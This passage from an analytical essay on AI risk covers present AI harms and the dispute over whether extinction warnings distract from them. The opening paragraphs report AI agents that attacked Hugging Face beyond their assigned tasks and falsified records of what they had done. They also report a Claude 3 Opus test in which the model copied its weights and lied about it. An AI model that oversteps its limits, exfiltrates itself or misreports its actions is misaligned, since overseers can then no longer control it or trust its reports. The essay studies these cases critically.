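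The agents also did things that no feed or risk score does. They divided up work and pursued plans over several days. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the others. METR found false records of what the agent had done in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although it saw only small-scale falsification. Agents joined the attack even after recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. This weakens Thorstad's argument from understanding, because a model can recognise a limit and still cross it.

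It does not refute his main point. The agents sought access to other systems to pass a test, and METR's main findings do not describe an attempt to gain lasting power over people. Some agents refused to take part, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. METR's account of motives is tentative because its investigators relied heavily on other AI agents, often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Christiano had predicted that people would struggle to distinguish a proxy that has broken down completely from a system that no longer pursues the proxy, and the incident seems closer to the first.

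The agents did not escape human control for good. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI could still identify the model responsible and control its access, and that a model nobody could find or shut down would be a different and harder problem. Fortune also described an earlier test in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, under strong instructions to pursue a goal, copied what it took to be its own weights to another server and then lied about it. Resistance to correction has appeared in tests, but researchers designed those tests to look for it.

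OpenAI stopped the cybersecurity tests, investigated and called the incident a "warning shot". *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes two bills proposed in Congress. One would require AI developers to publish safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe), report critical incidents and submit to audits. The other would require companies to be able to turn off their AI systems quickly. The post says it may be too soon to credit the incident for either bill. According to The Decoder, METR asked companies to keep systematic records of such events and let independent researchers examine the worst ones. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

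### Lessons for later systems

Whatever one thinks about extinction, one practical lesson from present failures is that harm can continue for a long time before anyone notices it. Researchers reported the bias in the hospital risk score in 2019, using patient records from as early as 2013. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, eight days after its agents began to attack Hugging Face. That delay was much shorter, but the agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and the same delay allows more damage as systems act faster.

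Tests can also mislead developers, as they did with the hospital score and the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. An independent measure of the real goal would have helped in both cases, but it might not be enough for agents that work out how a test operates and falsify its records. Experience with feeds and risk scores offers almost no guidance on testing such agents.

Commercial pressure will probably remain a problem too. Meta's limits on enforcement against scam adverts and OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o fit Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that competition will push companies to accept less human control. But the threat of fines in Taiwan changed Meta's behaviour, so governments can counter this pressure while they still have power over the companies.

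Present cases cannot establish whether more capable systems will seek power on a catastrophic scale, and they are weak evidence about whether people could correct such systems in time. Developers, courts and researchers have so far been able to try again after each failure, but people who prioritise extinction risk fear a failure that leaves no second chance. A long record of successful repairs would not rule out such a failure. Equally, society's failure to fix engagement-ranked feeds is not evidence that an AI system would take control. Testing capable agents directly would provide more useful evidence. For example, researchers could tell agents to stop when stopping would mean losing the score, and record how often they comply.

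## Has talk of extinction drawn attention away from present harms?

Warnings that AI could wipe out humanity became much more prominent in 2023, and critics soon complained that they distracted people from harms AI was already causing. These critics claimed both that extinction had come to dominate public talk of AI risk and that present harms received less attention as a result. Studies of news coverage count against the first claim. The second is probably wrong about public opinion, but nobody has tested it properly for legislators, funders or newsrooms.

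Extinction can take up a larger share of AI risk coverage without crowding out other risks. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 stories about AI risk in one year, 5 of them on extinction, and 300 the next year, 60 of them on extinction. Extinction's share has risen from 5% to 20%, but stories about other risks have also risen, from 95 to 240. Extinction has crowded them out only if the paper would have published more than 240 of them without the extinction coverage.

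### How the dispute developed

This complaint predates ChatGPT. In 2016, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo wrote in *Nature* that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published in 2022, experts also worried that stories about superintelligence might distract people from more pressing issues.

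The argument grew heated in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on large-scale risks, called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors replied within days that focusing on hypothetical risks ignored the harms of existing systems. The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction on 30 May. In June, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called extinction risk a "ghost story" that was taking over the debate about what regulation should do.

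That November, the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle bias, misinformation and job losses. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. But the committee did not rule out catastrophe.

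Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. In October, the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) repeated critics' earlier objection, dismissing such warnings as speculative and arguing that job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power needed immediate attention.

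### What news articles and policy reports discuss

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined which risks journalists write about. They collected English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to identify and classify the harms mentioned in 16,312 of them. An article could fall into more than one category.

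| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as discrimination and loss of privacy | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as relying too much on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

About a quarter of the articles mentioned economic risks, over three times as many as mentioned existential risks. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%).

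The language model's mistakes are unlikely to change this finding. The team reported only categories in which the model had found at least 70% of the examples that human readers identified. If it missed 30% of the articles on existential risk and wrongly included none, the true share would still be only about 10%. More seriously, the study counts a front-page story and a short item equally. An average over nearly three years may also hide a peak in the middle of 2023. The researchers also could not retrieve most of the articles they looked for, partly because of paywalls.

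*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same researchers, found a similar order of priorities in six countries. In the United States, 37% of articles on AI's harms mentioned social, economic or environmental risks and 31% mentioned deliberate misuse. Another 20% mentioned failures and safety problems, a category that includes extinction but also unreliable chatbots. The articles came from the same database and period as those in the earlier study, so this is not independent confirmation.

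Media coverage of AI became more alarmed after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of AI articles containing language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and that warning language became three times as common. Unexplained references to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" also became more frequent. These vague references may have made extinction seem a more common subject than it was.

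Some critics also group talk of extinction with other claims about AI's power. *WHO and artificial intelligence* argues that public debate largely reproduces "strong" narratives about AI, which include extinction and superintelligence but also the idea that AI is a powerful transformative force. Many people who worry about jobs would accept that idea.

Policy documents show even less sign of preoccupation with catastrophe. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed reports by official AI committees in 18 American states. About 13% of the reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57% of the research papers used as a benchmark. Misinformation was mentioned in 44% of the reports. The reports emphasised AI's benefits more than its risks, and tended to discuss the risks briefly and without specifics. In these states, enthusiasm for AI probably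 drew more attention away from present harms than fear of extinction did.

### What candidates talked about in 2026

AI became a prominent issue in the American midterm elections of November 2026, mostly because of its effects on everyday life. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, rising electricity bills linked to data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's briefing *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* (2026) reported in August that opposition to data centres was uniting otherwise divided voters. Merchant's *A generative election* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 races for federal office or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres.

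Observers disagree about how much AI affected the 2026 midterms. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that people voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and that 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks opposition to data centres helped to shape key races. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victory partly to voters' anxiety about AI.

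Hashim (2026) is more cautious in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, judging that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, add that AI was probably connected to issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and corruption. The exit poll cannot show whether AI decided votes, because its question combined AI with data centres and people could name several major factors.

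Warnings of catastrophe grew at the same time, but mostly outside American election campaigns. Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. In the same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. American candidates still campaigned on jobs and bills.

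However, the election drew little attention to some of the best-documented present harms. Electricity bills have nothing to do with proxy objectives, and WilmerHale's list of leading campaign issues does not include the scores that agencies use in welfare, health care and courts. If something drew attention away from those scores in 2026, concern about data centres is at least as likely a cause as talk of extinction.

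### Testing distraction in an experiment

The most direct test of the second claim is a set of three experiments by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people online between February and June 2024, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. The main groups were:

- People who read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity.
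- People who read five about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation.
- People who read five about AI's benefits.
- A control group, who read none.

The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

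Headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The next table shows how the same headlines changed people's ratings of immediate harms. If the headlines distracted people from those harms, the change would be negative.

| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
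|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first of these changes, the increase of 0.18, was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing several hypotheses. The fall of 0.42 in perceived impact narrowly missed the usual threshold (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, against a cut-off of 0.05). This fall is the study's best evidence for distraction, but the third experiment was larger and found no such fall. A simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which would hardly matter even if it were real.

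In the third experiment, participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though human extinction would be worse than almost any present harm. They may have used the scale loosely, or found extinction too abstract to rate. The ratings are therefore better evidence of which risks people find believable than of how they would weigh one against the other.

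The experiments also leave out much of what critics worry about. Participants read a few headlines once, whereas people follow the news for years. Participants could also rate every risk as serious, because the scales did not force them to choose. A legislator with time for one AI bill has to choose, and so does an editor with one reporter on the subject. Hoes worded her conclusion cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of attention to present problems.

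### What worries people and what moves them to act

A message test from October 2025 did force people to choose. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans different selections from 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a politician.

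Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health ranked lower. Extinction came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. When extinction and present harms compete directly for public attention, present harms therefore seem more likely to get it.

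Each theme had only three messages, so their wording could have affected the ranking. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health theme's overall result. The researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI's risks, and the result supports the change of strategy they recommend. But they take extinction risk seriously, and want campaigners to use everyday concerns to build support for rules that would also reduce it.

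Trippenbach and colleagues also report that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots. A present harm apparently did more to interest the public in regulation than years of warnings about extinction.

Polls suggest that people worry about both AI's social effects and losing control of it when asked about each separately. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. In various polls, around 60% of people also said they were concerned about losing control of AI. But respondents in the five-country survey ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment.

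By late 2026, AI had risen up the political agenda. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan argued that voters had backed limits on AI. Transformer published her article alongside a poll in which voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown. Voters might favour a slowdown because of jobs, electricity bills or extinction, so the poll does not show which concern is strongest.

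### Searches and grants after the 2023 warnings

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks the distraction argument into premises. It examines whether talk of existential risk caused politicians to focus on future AI, and whether this focus would take attention from current harms. It concludes that the argument is largely unsupported, citing Grunewald (2023), who found that policy and public debate had not ignored current harms as interest in existential risk grew.

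Google searches are consistent with the conclusion that talk of extinction has not drawn attention away from present harms. Searches for "algorithmic bias" were about 0.5 standard deviations higher after the extinction warnings of spring 2023 than in the months between ChatGPT's release and those warnings, and searches for "AI ethics" were about 1 standard deviation higher. Several critics of extinction talk, including Whittaker and Bender, also gained Twitter followers faster during or soon after the surge in warnings. However, ChatGPT had increased interest in AI generally, which could have hidden a small distraction effect.

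Funding for some of the best-known critics also grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, roughly four times as much per year. Ford's grants to Gebru's institute rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

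These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding but not a slower loss. Foundations often decide on grants months in advance, and two well-known organisations may not be typical. We also cannot tell how much these organisations would have received if nobody had talked about extinction.

People concerned with extinction have had more money than those who focus on present harms. Thorstad notes that the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million for work on existential risk. In the midterms, according to Gage, political groups concerned with AI safety or the power of AI companies spent $44.4 million, and industry groups spent $27.9 million. Gage's "AI ethics" faction, which focuses on present harms, spent nothing on campaigns. Despite this imbalance, candidates campaigned mainly on present concerns. The money may matter more after an election, when officials write laws and choose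 advisers.

### Who sets the agenda and who gives advice

Critics can accept the evidence on public opinion and still argue that talk of extinction has distorted policy. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, warned in 2023 that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". A few officials decide what a summit discusses, which experts testify and what a new agency measures. If they invite mainly people who study catastrophe, they may hear little about benefit claimants or patients, whatever the public thinks.

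The critics' best example is the Bletchley summit. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and other signatories complained in an open letter that it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Some people outside rich countries make a similar objection. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that people can be concerned about future suffering while ignorant of actual suffering, and cites misinformation in Kenya, which was a problem before today's chatbots existed.

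The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts individuals from present harms. It leaves open whether such talk affects institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention, and cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues suggesting that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

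Supporters of work on extinction risk reply that attention to either concern helps the other. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, addressed discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the dangers of the most powerful models. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Narayanan said in 2025 that he had been wrong to accept the distraction argument. He saw the order as one of many cases in which campaigners for AI safety and AI ethics had benefited from each other, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

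Later events also suggest that talk of extinction was not the main obstacle to action on present harms. The Trump administration dismantled Biden's AI policies because it saw them as barriers to innovation, as Migineishvili and colleagues recount, and proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Congress rejected. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models, citing the burden on AI companies and the possible effect on innovation. Campaigners on present harms and on catastrophic risk both lost to people who feared that regulation would slow the industry.

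This reply is convincing for broad measures such as Biden's order, but weaker for laws that cover only the most powerful models. Mandatory testing of those models would not help someone with a faulty welfare score. Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a bill in early 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. He thinks stricter liability for developers and limits on data centres are also possible. If only the testing and approval requirement became law after an election about jobs and electricity bills, the critics' argument about agendas would look considerably stronger.

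### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Researchers could test the argument by classifying every hearing, bill and official consultation on AI by subject. They could then compare states where legislators took up a bill on catastrophic risk with similar states where nobody proposed one. If work on discrimination or welfare scores fell behind in the first group, that would be good evidence that attention to catastrophic risk displaces attention to present harms. If it kept pace or grew faster, the two concerns would seem to be independent or to increase attention to each other.

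Research money is harder to study, because a grant for work on extinction might otherwise have gone to malaria research or a university building rather than to work on present harms. Foundations know which applications they turned down and why, and could release those records. Newspapers could show how many reporters they assigned to AI and which stories those reporters dropped.

The claim about advisers may be the easiest to check, because the lists of people who testify or sit on advisory bodies are often public. Researchers would need to count the experts on present harms and calculate their share of the total. If the number of these experts stayed the same while their share fell, they would have kept their access to officials but faced more competition for influence.
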